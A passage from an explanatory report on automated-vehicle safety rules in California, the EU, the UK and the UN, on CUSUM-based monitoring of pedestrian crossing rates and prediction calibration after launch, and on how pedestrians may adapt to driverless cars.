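California's 2026 rules are binding. Besides the 25,000 miles, a manufacturer that wants to amend its permit must submit an updated safety case, supported by data from road tests or simulation. Heavy trucks need 250,000 miles, up to 200,000 of which can come from outside the state. That is generous, given how little an operator can carry over from one place to another under the conservative method. A first application must include data on miles, collisions, braking events and, for driverless systems, vehicles that got stuck. It does not have to include data on pedestrian behaviour, though an operator could put its crossing rates in the safety case.

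The European Union also has binding approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios. According to slides by DG GROW, the European Commission's industry department, the minimum set of scenarios includes pedestrians and cyclists crossing urban roads, rural roads and motorways. The rules don't specify how often pedestrians cross.

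In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles under which authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard covers pedestrians only implicitly.

The United Nations rules are more detailed but not yet binding. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum approved them in June 2026, and they require audited safety management, monitoring after launch and performance at least as good as a competent human driver's. They come in two versions for two groups of countries.

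One is a global technical regulation, which each country has to put into its own law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that it would not change American law automatically and that the draft set no numerical performance limits. The regulation does require manufacturers to describe other road users and the traffic context as part of the ODD.

The other is UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale. According to the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months of July 30, 2026. It therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027. An annex to the draft lists pedestrian and cyclist behaviours, according to a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

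The passage that deals most directly with base rates is in draft guidance to these UN rules. If a new area falls within the existing ODD, the operator may not need to change it. But if traffic laws or behaviour there differ from those the system has shown it can handle, the operator would have to amend its safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that an earlier proposal added the words "or traffic behaviour" because an ODD doesn't define how people behave in traffic. The guidance could come up for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Even if adopted, it would still be guidance, and it wouldn't specify how large a difference in behaviour would require an amendment.

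Another proposal to the UN group would have safety cases account for the lower predictability of children and animals where relevant to the ODD, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In May 2026, the experts agreed to keep exploring it. On a school street, accounting for this unpredictability could matter more than any average crossing rate.

Industry standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. UL 4600 covers how to build a safety case, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that it encourages using evidence from operation. ISO 34503 provides a common vocabulary for describing an ODD. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough, and a wrong prior is such a hazard. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation* is presented as guidance and includes activities after launch.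 California gives such standards some indirect force by requiring the safety case to address "safety of the intended function" in line with relevant standards.

In the US, federal guidance is voluntary too. NHTSA is considering new chapters on behavioural competencies and driverless deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

### Monitoring after launch

After launch, an operator should track the crossing rate in each context and the calibration of the model's predictions, because either can change without the other. If a new bus stop doubles the number of people who cross mid-block, a good model may recognise most of them and stay calibrated, but the car will still face twice as many chances to fail. If people start giving different cues before they cross, the crossing rate may stay the same while the predictions get worse.

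Checking the totals once a month is too slow, and checking them every day against a 5% significance test produces constant false alarms. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard solution from factory quality control. To watch for a rise in the crossing rate from 2% to 4%, the operator updates a running score *S* after each encounter *i*:

$$S_i = \max\left(0,\; S_{i-1} + \ln\frac{P(y_i \mid 4\%)}{P(y_i \mid 2\%)}\right)$$

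Here $y_i$ records whether the person stepped out. The score rises by 0.69 for each person who steps out and falls by 0.02 for each person who waits. It never falls below zero, so a long period in which few people step out can't offset a later increase. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a chosen threshold. The table gives approximate averages for people who act independently.

| Alarm threshold | Encounters between false alarms, if the rate is still 2% | Encounters before the alarm, if the rate has risen to 4% |
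|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,300 | 280 |
| 5 | 28,000 | 540 |
| 7 | 215,000 | 790 |

If a context has 500 encounters a day, a threshold of 5 detects the change in about a day and gives a false alarm every eight weeks. An operator with 48 such contexts would get almost one false alarm a day, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. With a threshold of 7, the whole service would have a false alarm about every nine days, and detection would take about half a day longer. That delay is acceptable here, but it would be longer in a context with few encounters. On a freeway shoulder, 790 encounters might take months to accumulate, so the operator needs another trigger, such as a review of every person who steps into a lane.

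The same method works for calibration. The operator replaces the 2% with the model's own probability for each person, and the 4% with the probability at twice those odds. A second score at half the odds would detect a model that has begun to predict too many crossings and is braking for people who wait. In both versions, the operator should count groups rather than individuals, because otherwise one crowd crossing together could set off the alarm.

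The operator should decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. A sensible first step is to lower speeds in the affected context while people label a random sample of recent encounters. Lower speeds do little harm if the alarm is false. If the labels confirm that the model is underestimating crossings, the operator should suspend service on those streets or during those hours until it has corrected and retested the model.

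Withdrawing the whole service makes sense if the fault extends beyond one context, or if a fix has already failed. Waymo's cars, for example, drove into another closed freeway work zone after a recall meant to prevent this. A recurrence like that is evidence that the software is still faulty and that the operator doesn't fully understand the problem.

Regulators can impose similar limits. The California DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and operating weather when public safety requires it, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The draft UN guidance also covers safety performance indicators, which companies use to monitor their vehicles after launch, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. Crossing rates and calibration by context would be natural choices for these indicators.

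### When pedestrians adapt to the cars

Monitoring has to continue even where streets and signals stay the same, because the cars may change how people behave. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) uses game theory to explain why. A pedestrian who steps in front of a human-driven car takes the risk that the driver is distracted or aggressive. If automated cars reliably stop, that risk disappears and people can cross whenever they like. The cars would then be slow in busy areas, and the crossing rate the operator measured before launch would be too low.

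There is less direct evidence than theory about how pedestrians respond to driverless cars. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume that looked like an empty car seat and studied 67 people who met the car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver, but they generally dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. This suggests that people don't behave very differently the first time they meet a driverless car. The study can't show how they behave after meeting one every day for a year, which is the situation Millard-Ball's argument concerns.

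There is better evidence that pedestrians adjust to the drivers around them. For example, they cross more hesitantly in the South Asian footage than in the clip from Toronto, where drivers usually yield. A fleet that always yields could make a city's pedestrians bolder, at least on streets where its cars are common.

An operator can test whether pedestrians behave differently around its driverless cars by comparing how often people step out in front of them and in front of human-driven cars at the same corners and hours. If the true rates are 3% and 2%, it needs about 3,800 independent encounters with each kind of car for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fixed cameras are the best source of data because they record both kinds of car from the same angle. The operator should repeat the comparison as the fleet grows, since people need time to learn what the cars do.

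If the rate does rise, the operator can update the prior, but pedestrians may also behave differently around other vehicles. Someone who has learned that a driverless car will stop may step out in front of a human driver who doesn't, or in front of another company's car that still uses the old rate. The operator's own crash data would not include any resulting collisions.
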